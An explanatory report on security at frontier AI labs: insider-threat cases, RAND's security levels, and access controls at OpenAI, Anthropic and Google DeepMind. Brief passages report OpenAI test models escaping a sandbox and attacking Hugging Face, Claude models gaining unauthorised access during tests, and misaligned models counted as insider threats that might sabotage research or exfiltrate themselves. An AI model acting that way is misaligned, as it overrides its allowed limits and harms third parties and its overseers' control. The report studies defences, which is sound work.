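# Information security at frontier AI labs and its effects on open research and staff retention

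## What do AI labs protect, from whom, and what is meant by open research?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Information security at such a lab means protecting its models, research and data from unauthorized access and tampering. Many of the measures are also common at banks, such as encryption, strong passwords and prompt software updates. Others affect researchers' daily work more. A lab may decide which projects a researcher can see, record what staff do on its systems, and require approval before anyone publishes a paper or gives a talk. AI researchers are used to discussing their work freely, and even security specialists disagree about whether the extra protection is worth the lost collaboration.

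### What there is to steal

Of the assets AI labs protect, model weights get the most attention. These are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American policy research organisation RAND (2024), explains the financial incentive to steal them. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief avoids the training cost, as well as any monitoring and usage limits the lab puts on its own service.

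Weights are large, which helps the defender. RAND estimated that frontier models take up terabytes of storage and expected them to grow. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes, and the lab caps outgoing traffic from the servers that hold it at one megabyte a second. Copying the file out would take about 23 days of continuous transfer, long enough for a security team to notice. Such a cap is an egress control, a limit on what data can leave a network and how much. Few people need the raw file, because most uses of a model only require sending it an input and getting a result back. A lab can build an interface that allows this without letting users copy the weights.

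The same cap does not protect a lab's algorithmic secrets, which are the unpublished methods, code and experimental results that make training cheaper or models better. Ten kilobytes of notes would pass through it in a hundredth of a second, and an engineer who remembers the idea need not use the network. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the weights report, found these secrets scattered across code, documents, chat messages, slides and people's memories. Participants in its workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which modern language models rest, could get out through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Many more people also have to know a method than have to handle the weights, because they are improving it or making it run faster.

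Stolen weights give a thief one model, ready to run, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The gains can be large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. But outsiders can infer some methods from how a product behaves, so a rival that suddenly catches up has not necessarily stolen anything.

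Plans, such as release dates or chip purchases, are as easy to pass on as methods but usually go stale sooner. The loss of user data, meaning the conversations and files that customers submit, hurts the customers first. Because this data arrives continuously through a public product, protecting it depends heavily on who inside the company may look at it and how long the company keeps it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force that works with lab security staff, adds training data, which an attacker could poison, and model outputs, which a rival could use to train an imitation. A lab that sells access to a model can hardly keep the model's outputs secret from customers.

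### Who might take it

Outside attackers range from hobbyists to intelligence agencies, and RAND sorts them by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Insiders are harder to sort. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. This includes contractors and former employees.

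A thief takes secrets for personal gain, perhaps to found a company or impress the next employer. A recruited agent takes them for someone else, usually a state or a criminal group, after a bribe, a threat or a seduction. Sometimes the sponsor trains the agent first and then gets them hired. A leaker passes information to journalists, friends or the public without permission, out of grievance, conviction or vanity. A careless employee means no harm. CISA separates negligence, where someone knows the rule and ignores it, from accident, such as mistyping an email address. For algorithmic secrets, carelessness may matter as much as malice. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were most concerned about secrets getting out through people, including staff who let something slip in a casual conversation or a conference talk, sometimes to someone who steered the conversation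 to learn it.

Whistleblowers also disclose things their employer would rather keep quiet, and their disclosures may look identical to leaks in a monitoring log. They differ from leakers in what they disclose and why. US federal rules protect government staff who disclose information they reasonably believe shows a breach of law, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. By that standard, someone who tells a regulator that a lab skipped a legally required safety test has exposed the lab's conduct without giving rivals information they could use to build a better model. The distinction is harder to draw when the evidence of misconduct is itself secret, such as a test report that also describes how the lab trained the model. Then it matters who received the report and whether the person disclosed more than the complaint needed.

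Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list whistleblower protection as a security measure, but they describe it as a way for staff to report security problems, such as a colleague abusing access, without fear of reprisal. It does not obviously cover concerns that a model is unsafe or that the company has misled the public. There is also a risk that monitoring deters whistleblowers as well as thieves. POGO's *Insider Threat Programs Could Chill Whistleblowing, Agency Warns* describes guidance in which the US Office of Special Counsel, the main protector of federal whistleblowers, urged agencies to check their insider-threat programmes for this effect. The guidance covers government agencies and not private labs, but it is hard to see why the effect would be limited to government.

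Thiergart and colleagues also count misaligned AI models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab, as a distinct insider threat. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, from Apollo Research, makes a similar case about models working inside government agencies. The draft standard has no measures aimed specifically at such models yet, because defences against hostile states address much of the same threat. A lab could therefore tighten access without distrusting its staff any more than before, but the restrictions would still affect them.

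### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report introduced a scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker that a system should withstand. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 has all the measures of SL1 and SL2. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a scale for methods, ISL1 to ISL5, using the same five classes of attacker. They relabelled the original levels WSL, for weights. A lab can set the two levels separately and might, in their example, protect weights at level 4 and methods at level 2.

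| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Examples of measures for weights (2024) | Examples of measures for methods (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur: one person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls and logs; multifactor login | Internal test models kept off the public internet |
| 2 | Professional opportunist: one skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; tracking of copies | Need-to-know sharing; exit procedures for leavers |
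| 3 | Crime syndicate or industrial spy: ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Fewer people with access; approval by more than one person; insider-threat programme | Formal compartments; screening of new hires; software that flags unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Standard operation by a leading state agency: 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on output rate; occasional integrity tests of staff | Review of papers and social media; travel approval; reporting of relationships |
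| 5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states: 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone | No remote work; no one working across the top compartments; on-site living quarters |

RAND is less confident about level 5. It says a system at levels 1 to 4 "can likely thwart" the attacker in question, but that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. Insiders aren't included among the attackers until level 3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a level 2 system. RAND puts a single researcher in the same class as a ten-person crime syndicate because defending against either takes a similar investment. For methods, rules about who may share what with whom begin at level 2, and by level 4 they extend to a researcher's publications, travel and private relationships. A lab that fears only ordinary hackers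 has little reason to restrict its researchers much, but on this account such rules are the only way to keep methods from a foreign intelligence service.

RAND offers the scale as a rough guide based on expert judgement, not as a certificate. For the 2024 report, the team interviewed 32 people, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. They largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about what stronger security requires. Some thought the level 3 measures were enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted the number cut to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The report from the 2026 workshop warns that levels 4 and 5 would slow research and strain collaboration. This forecast is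 plausible, but only one of the workshop's twenty participants had expertise in AI research, and most were specialists in security or intelligence.

The scale has changed little since 2024. A June 2024 revision corrected formatting and added acknowledgements and some appendix material. The larger developments are the 2026 scale for methods and the work on SL5, which RAND in 2024 judged "currently not possible". Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of their standard in March 2026. They want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology states in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at frontier labs falls short of SL5 and will probably still fall short when AI can automate AI research.

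### Three senses of open research

People who complain that a lab has become less open may mean that it publishes fewer papers, less code and vaguer technical reports. They may mean that colleagues inside the lab no longer see each other's results. Or they may mean that researchers have stopped talking to outsiders, including academics, friends at other companies and the evaluators who test models before release.

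A lab can restrict publishing, internal sharing or outside contact without restricting the others. It could stop publishing its training methods and still let every employee read every internal result, or publish dozens of safety papers while keeping its teams from seeing one another's work. Publication review (internal approval before a paper, post or talk goes out) limits publishing, need-to-know access limits internal sharing, and travel rules and warnings about strangers who ask probing questions limit outside contact. Tighter control over what leaves the lab may even allow more internal sharing, since managers who trust that nothing will leak have less reason to stop employees from talking to one another.

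The evidence on publication also differs from the evidence on internal sharing. Anyone can count papers, though a count doesn't show what the authors left out. Few people other than staff can see internal sharing, so claims about it depend on what current and former employees are willing to say, and confidentiality agreements may limit that.

Releasing a model's weights to the public is separate from all three. A company can release the weights while explaining almost nothing about how it trained the model, or describe a method in full while keeping the weights private.

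### Leaving, and two claims about cause

Departures include resignations, which the employee chooses, and dismissals, which the employer chooses. Poaching is a resignation prompted by a rival's offer, usually of money, computing power or a better job. The attrition rate, the share of staff who leave in a year, normally counts all of these together.

A hypothetical lab with 100 researchers introduces strict compartments and loses ten of them over the next year, an attrition rate of 10 per cent. It dismisses two for leaking, five go to a competitor that doubles their pay, and three resign with nothing lined up. The two dismissals result directly from enforcement, but they don't show that researchers were unwilling to stay. The five who join the competitor may have mixed motives, since researchers who are happy at work are presumably harder to poach. The three who resign are the most obvious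 candidates for having been driven out by the new rules, but they may have left because of a manager, family or exhaustion.

One of the two causal claims in dispute is that security controls reduce openness, in at least one of its three senses. Good evidence would show that openness fell after a lab introduced a specific control on a known date. It would also have to address the rival explanation that labs keep quiet to stay ahead of competitors. This is hard to rule out because the same method is often both a trade secret and a target for spies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give both commercial advantage and national security as reasons for guarding such methods, and a manager who blocks a paper may not know which reason weighed more.

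The other claim is that security controls, or the loss of openness they cause, make people leave. One researcher might accept badge checks and monitoring software but quit over a ban on publishing, since papers are how scientists build a reputation outside their employer. Another might not care about publishing but leave because they hate being monitored. People also leave for higher pay, over disagreements about the company's direction or to found a start-up, and these departures can look the same from outside.

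Attrition can also lead to tighter security. Departing researchers take their knowledge of a lab's methods with them, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat former employees as a separate leak route. A lab that keeps losing people to rivals therefore has a reason to restrict what the remaining staff can see. Tighter controls and higher attrition would then occur together, but the departures would have come first.

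## How serious is the insider threat at AI labs?

Only a handful of insider cases at AI companies have become public, and how much each one establishes depends on how far it has gone in court. A civil complaint is one side's account. An indictment means a grand jury heard the prosecution's evidence and found probable cause. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Of the cases below, only that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, has led to a conviction.

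### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputer designs

Ding worked on software for Google's AI data centres. From May 2022 he copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of those chips into a single supercomputer. The pages would have helped anyone trying to train models at Google's scale, though they did not contain model weights.

He pasted text from Google's files into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. This got past systems that detect transfers of the original files. Meanwhile, he discussed a senior post at one Chinese technology company and founded another. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work.

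Google did not notice Ding's uploads for more than a year and a half. In December 2023 it caught him uploading more files, this time from China. Ding said he only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. He then resigned, and Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. It searched his network history only then, and found the earlier uploads.

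The evidence had therefore been in Google's logs all along. Preventing uploads from work laptops to personal accounts would have blocked this route, and checking the logs earlier would have stopped the copying sooner. Need-to-know access would have limited what he could see, though some of the material was presumably close to his own job.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced four counts of trade secret theft against Ding. A later indictment charged him with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that a foreign government will benefit. The evidence included his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he offered to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international standards. In January 2026 a San Francisco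 jury convicted him on all fourteen counts. Each theft count carries up to ten years in prison and each espionage count up to fifteen.

Ding's lawyers argued that documents open to thousands of Google employees could not be trade secrets. The jury disagreed, but the argument has some legal basis, because US law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A lab that shares everything with all its employees therefore risks weakening its case against a thief. That gives it a legal reason to restrict internal sharing, even if it doubts that the restrictions would prevent theft.

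A second prosecution also involves Google. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes the indictment of three San Jose engineers for conspiracy, theft and obstruction of justice. Prosecutors allege that confidential data went to several unauthorised locations, including Iran.

### xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

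Elon Musk's company xAI has alleged in lawsuits that OpenAI, a competitor a few miles away, benefited from insiders taking its confidential information. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an early engineer on its chatbot Grok, alleging that he had copied confidential files about Grok from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July, around the time he sold about $7 million of company stock. Li resigned three days after the alleged copying, having accepted a job at OpenAI.

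xAI says it found the copying on 11 August, while reviewing logs from software meant to detect and prevent this kind of transfer. It also says that Li admitted in a handwritten note to taking files, and that he had renamed some of them and deleted records to hide it. A federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order preserves the situation while a case proceeds and does not settle whether he stole anything.

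If xAI's dates are right, the usual precaution of closing an employee's accounts on resignation would have come three days too late. The software recorded the transfer but evidently did not prevent it. A rule that blocked copying to personal storage, or required a second person to approve it, would have been more likely to prevent the transfer, but it would also hinder engineers with innocent reasons to move files.

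In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging a campaign to obtain xAI's secrets by hiring its staff. The complaint also cited a second engineer, who allegedly sent source code to a personal device, and a finance executive who knew how xAI builds data centres so quickly. OpenAI called the suit harassment by Musk and said it had no interest in other labs' secrets. In February 2026 Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that it described the conduct of former xAI employees but alleged no facts showing that OpenAI had told them to take anything or had used what they took. Hiring several people from one rival in a short time is ordinary competition unless there is evidence of something more.

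### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) recounts from the criminal complaint that someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Security cameras had recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, on several dates near the room, which he was not authorized to use. The FBI arrested him on 9 October and OpenAI fired him.

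The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* dates a still from the footage to 5 October, five days after staff found the recorder. It shows a man whom prosecutors identify as Alfozan looking behind the television. Investigators were presumably watching to see who would come back for the recorder. Prosecutors also say Alfozan used his wife's account with an AI chatbot to research how to build a recorder that could encrypt its files and let someone listen live.

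Network controls do little against a hidden recorder if its owner can collect the memory card by hand. The obvious defences are physical: a door that opens only for people on a list, disabled USB ports, and regular searches for devices. RAND's 2026 report on protecting methods warned about overheard conversations, and planting a microphone deliberately exploits the same weakness. Restricting documents may even make bugging more attractive, because meetings become one of the few places where secrets from different projects are discussed together.

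One earlier step did leave a digital trail. A court filing described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) alleges that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and find out which of them were likely to meet Saudi ministers. An assistant that searches a company's documents lets an insider find information without knowing where to look, unless it shows each user only what that user is already allowed to see.

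Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. His Saudi connections came up mainly in the argument over whether he would flee. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reports prosecutors' claims that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for a new AI venture, and that a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to leave the country the day after his arrest. His lawyers answered that he had bought the family's original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, for a paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. He had lived in the United States for 15 years and was weeks from a citizenship interview.

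In late November, prosecutors alleged that Alfozan had also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential material, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). This seems to conflict with a motion by his lawyer, David Rizk, which said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia (quoted from a CNBC report in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). Prosecutors replied that Rizk was wrong to presume their investigation was over. Both sides could be partly right, because evidence that someone copied files does not show why he did it or who received them.

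In October, Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in jail, troubled by the Saudi consulate's offer to pay whatever bond the court set. On 24 November he approved release, saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." Alfozan was to pay half of the $1 million bond, and three friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

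The next day, prosecutors asked for Alfozan to be returned to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December. His lawyer says he is complying with every condition of his release, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026) puts the start of his trial in January 2027. The public evidence about the device looks fairly strong, but the evidence about who would have received the recordings is much weaker.

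### An outside attacker in 2023

Early in 2023, an outside hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an employee forum. The New York Times reported the intrusion in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI. They believed that the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government and that no customer data had been taken.

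Vetting employees or monitoring them for disloyalty would not have helped here. Stronger logins might have kept the hacker out. Dividing the forum by project would have limited what a single break-in or a dishonest employee could expose, but honest staff would also have lost access to the parts of the forum outside their own projects.

### What people take with them when they leave

In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Yew Tan. The lawsuit describes in unusual detail how people can take secrets to a new employer. It concerns consumer hardware rather than AI models, since OpenAI is developing its own device. *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026) sets out Apple's allegations, which cover several ways information can move between companies.

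Liu, an engineer, allegedly kept a work laptop when he left Apple for OpenAI, found that a login bug still let him into Apple's network, and downloaded dozens of confidential files. Recovering the laptop and shutting off its access would have stopped that. But Apple also says that Liu's friend Yu-Ting Peng stayed at Apple for about four more months and kept telling him about secret projects. Tan allegedly used job interviews to get information, mentioning Apple's project codenames and asking candidates to bring prototypes. Checks on departing staff do not cover a friend who still works at the company or a candidate in a job interview.

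OpenAI told Forlini that it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets". Apple says OpenAI has hired about 400 of its former employees. Most presumably took no files, but they still remember what they worked on. California, where many frontier labs have their main offices, does not enforce agreements not to join a competitor. A lab can forbid a former researcher to use its secrets, but these can be hard to distinguish from general skill. Someone who knows that an expensive experiment failed can keep a new employer from repeating it without copying anything or even saying why.

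A security measure could backfire by causing more people to leave with sensitive knowledge. Suppose 200 people at a lab know a valuable method and 10 per cent of them, or 20 people, leave each year. If the lab introduces intrusive monitoring that annoys staff and raises attrition to 15 per cent, 30 people who know the method will leave each year. If the lab instead used compartments to halve the number who know the method, the same rise in attrition would mean 15 such departures. Attrition would have to exceed 20 per cent before the compartments made things worse by this count. The danger is therefore greatest with controls that make work unpleasant without reducing what each person knows.

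Even with the lower number of departures, the method wouldn't stay secret for long. Someone who knows it leaves about every two and a half weeks if there are 20 departures a year, and about every three and a half weeks if there are 15. Not all of them join rivals or talk, but a rival needs only one good explanation. To keep a method secret for a year or more, a lab would probably have to confine it to a small group and keep that group happy. These figures are invented, and the example doesn't address whether tighter security makes researchers leave.

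Retaining staff does not fully solve the problem either, because the delayed stock awards that keep people at a company may also keep someone whose loyalty has moved elsewhere and who still has access. Prosecutors say that Alfozan told his royal contact he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested, meaning until he fully owned it. Apple alleges that Tan advised recruits to hide their plans and stay at Apple as long as they could.

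### Theft that nobody counts

These cases show that insiders can take valuable material from well-funded companies, sometimes for a long time, but not how often this happens, because nobody can count undetected thefts. Google found Ding's first year of uploads only after he uploaded more. If he had stopped in 2023 and resigned quietly, he might have founded his company without Google ever checking his earlier uploads. The known cases probably over-represent people who were careless or greedy, or whose move to a competitor gave reason for suspicion.

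A company that discovers a theft may also say nothing. The 2023 intrusion stayed out of the news for more than a year, until people familiar with it talked to a newspaper. Suing draws attention to weak security and may require a company to describe its secrets to a court. But a lawsuit can also damage a rival, and both xAI and Apple compete with OpenAI. Their complaints are more useful for learning how information might leak than for judging how much has leaked.

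Federal prosecutors are more likely to pursue cases with a foreign connection. When a secret passes between two Californian companies, the result is more likely to be a civil suit, a private settlement or no action at all. Prosecutions alone therefore cannot show that foreign employees steal more often than Americans do, though calls to screen foreign staff tend to follow arrests in foreign-linked cases.

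None of the insider cases is known to involve the weights of a frontier model. This might mean that labs guard weights well, that methods and plans are easier to carry and nearly as valuable, or that a competent thief has already taken weights without leaving a trace. People familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that outsiders could have obtained sensitive information fairly easily, but this doesn't establish that anyone did.

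The number of known cases is also a poor measure of whether security is improving. If a lab installs better monitoring and then catches three people in a year instead of one, theft may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

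## Which access controls have labs adopted, and how do they change research work?

In most of these cases, the employee used access that the company had given them. Access controls make such access less useful for theft by limiting what each person can open or do alone and by blocking ways to take data out. They can also keep honest researchers from getting something they need for an experiment.

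### How the controls work

Need-to-know access, also called compartmentalisation, starts with a list of people for each project. The code store, document system and chat channels show the project's material only to people on that list. Anyone else has to ask the project's owner, who can refuse. This limits what one dishonest employee or hijacked account can expose, but it doesn't stop someone on the list from stealing that project's material. Researchers have to wait for access, and they can't ask for results they don't know exist. If one team spends a month finding out that a training method fails, a team outside the compartment may spend another month finding out the same thing.

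Two-person authorisation requires a colleague to approve certain actions. An engineer who needs to copy model weights to a new group of servers files a request saying what they want to copy and why. Once a colleague has read and approved it, the system allows the copy and logs both names. A single thief or stolen password is then not enough to copy the weights. Two people working together can still get round the rule, and so can one thief whose colleague approves requests without reading them. The engineer also has to wait for approval, which matters little during the working day but a good deal at night if a training run has crashed and expensive chips are idle.

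Egress control can limit both where data goes and how fast it leaves a network, as in the earlier example of the two-terabyte model. Under a deny-by-default rule, the network blocks every outgoing connection except those to approved destinations, so malicious software on a server cannot send files to whoever planted it. The rule also stops research code from downloading things like software libraries and public datasets until someone approves the source. Data can still leave through an approved destination, or when someone photographs a screen.

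Labs isolate machines using air gaps and sandboxes. An air-gapped computer has no connection to outside networks, so people must carry data in and out by hand. This stops almost any remote attacker, but a researcher using the machine cannot look something up online or work from home. A sandbox lets a program run on a connected computer without reaching the rest of the machine or the network. It is far more convenient than an air gap, but it works only if the sandbox software has no flaw an attacker can exploit.

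Finally, a lab can reduce standing privileges, which are permissions that people hold even when they aren't using them. Instead, engineers request access when a task requires it, and the system withdraws it after a few hours. Someone who steals an engineer's password can then usually access very little. However, engineers have to request access again for every new task, and a task that overruns may stop halfway.

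### OpenAI's tents

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people close to OpenAI, that the company had overhauled its security. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI was developing projects in "tents" that only admitted staff could see into. McKay recounts in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that while OpenAI was building o1, its first reasoning model, only people cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office. OpenAI also kept its most sensitive technology on offline computers, required fingerprint scans for some areas, and denied its internal systems internet access by default.

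Working across teams became harder, and development slowed. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper, adding that OpenAI had since begun giving people access to only the projects they needed. This is one anonymous account, with no figures, but it suggests that all-or-nothing permissions caused some of these problems. Staff can share more work across teams if a lab can give them one document from a project without opening the whole project to them.

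OpenAI had been tightening security since 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Tents and fingerprint scanners do little to prevent distillation because customers can see the outputs, and OpenAI added other measures against it. The accusation presumably made managers more worried about Chinese competitors in general, and researchers then faced restrictions that had little to do with distillation.

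### The shared code repository

OpenAI looks much less closed in a November 2026 Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne. Five people familiar with the company said staff had raised concerns about its security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Staff took these concerns to top executives and the board, and some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

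OpenAI staff's main complaint about access was that the company kept most of its code in a single repository (a monorepo). Anyone who could open it could read technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The sheer density of the code may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, where staff feared that a determined person could find crucial information.

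A lab cannot hide one project's code inside a GitHub monorepo, because GitHub grants read access to the whole repository and not to individual folders (Plumb 2026, *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*). The lab can require certain people to approve changes to a folder, but everyone else with access to the repository can still read it. To hide the code, the lab has to move it to a separate repository, and engineers who maintain shared code may then be unable to see what their changes will break.

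The same arrangement helps an outsider who takes over a single account. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron started from a bug in OpenAI's public forum, hijacked an employee's account and reached the monorepo in less than 72 hours. They proposed one harmless change and stopped without reading the source code.

Three of Reuters' sources also said that researchers changed the tools for testing AI systems without regular security reviews, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it now reviews these tools periodically. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that OpenAI is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. The company said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain model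 weights or critical model details. One of Reuters' sources agreed that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work.

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI could have applied need-to-know access only to a few flagship projects in tents and left most of its code open to every engineer. In that case, researchers outside the tents may have noticed little change. The accounts may also describe different years, since Reuters does not date each complaint.

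One source said that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improving its security infrastructure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI said 25 per cent of its *product* engineers took part in a "sprint" to find and fix weaknesses. These are probably the same effort, although "sprint" implies that the engineers later returned to their old jobs. On 2 November OpenAI announced another sprint, this time with researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral Systems. It also promised to more than quadruple its rewards for people who report critical flaws.

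### OpenAI's research clusters after the Hugging Face attack

A different threat led to the August changes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models under test used an unknown software flaw to escape their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's response.

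OpenAI first paused its frontier models in its research computing clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a narrower, safer way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time. Some resumed, while others needed further changes. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any workload that runs model-written code. It set up network barriers so that breaking into one service should not, by itself, open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. It also removed shared services that an attacker might exploit and reduced standing privileges.

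OpenAI separately paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many workloads for Astra, a forthcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so researchers working on other things presumably waited longer.

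OpenAI designed these barriers to contain models, but they also affect people. A researcher whose experiment used to download files from the internet may have to rewrite it. The barriers also make it harder for a thief who has taken over one workload to reach anything else.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out the company's standing promises, which for unreleased weights include encryption, approval by more than one person and detailed logs. OpenAI also screens employees and contractors, and runs models in sandboxes with restricted egress by default. OpenAI describes the list as non-exhaustive, and the document does not mention tents.

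### Anthropic's protections and the insiders they left out

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4. Its announcement described more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access to model weights, a rule that staff computers could run only approved programs, and early limits on how much data could leave the systems that hold the weights.

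That same month, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires for more capable models. ASL-3 safeguards no longer had to stop insiders working for a state, or insiders who already had, or could request, access to systems that process weights. The second group includes many of the engineers whose work two-person authorisation interrupts. That requirement could still prevent one of them from acting alone, but Anthropic did not commit to defences that would stop them.

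Anthropic's current wording, in its Frontier Safety Roadmap (updated in October 2026), is vaguer. The company promises protections at least as rigorous as today's and aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It does not say in that passage whether those attackers include insiders, and it declines to guarantee any specific level of effectiveness in future.

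Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) gives more detail about the company's controls. The post followed incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, but most of the security changes it describes began in early April, months before Anthropic disclosed those incidents. The company had concluded that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that its own use of AI agents had outgrown its usual ways of controlling access. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

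Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic says weaknesses in its internal security did not contribute to the incidents it reported on 30 July, because those happened in an outside company's test environment that had internet access by mistake. Tighter access controls for Anthropic's own staff would therefore not have prevented them.

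Anthropic has been more doubtful about air gaps, saying in May 2026 that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and was running workloads in them to test how much they would reduce productivity. It has not published a figure. It plans to move systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. These should be easier to isolate than research, since they mostly take in requests and return answers, while researchers constantly change their code.

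Anthropic shows the full text of its roadmap to every full-time employee but removes passages from the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's security levels and bases them on what a model can do. It recommends roughly level 2 for a model that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, level 3 for one that greatly speeds up AI research, and level 4 for one that could automate that research. The framework largely leaves the choice of controls open, so a researcher could not tell from it whether they would still be able to see a colleague's results the next year.

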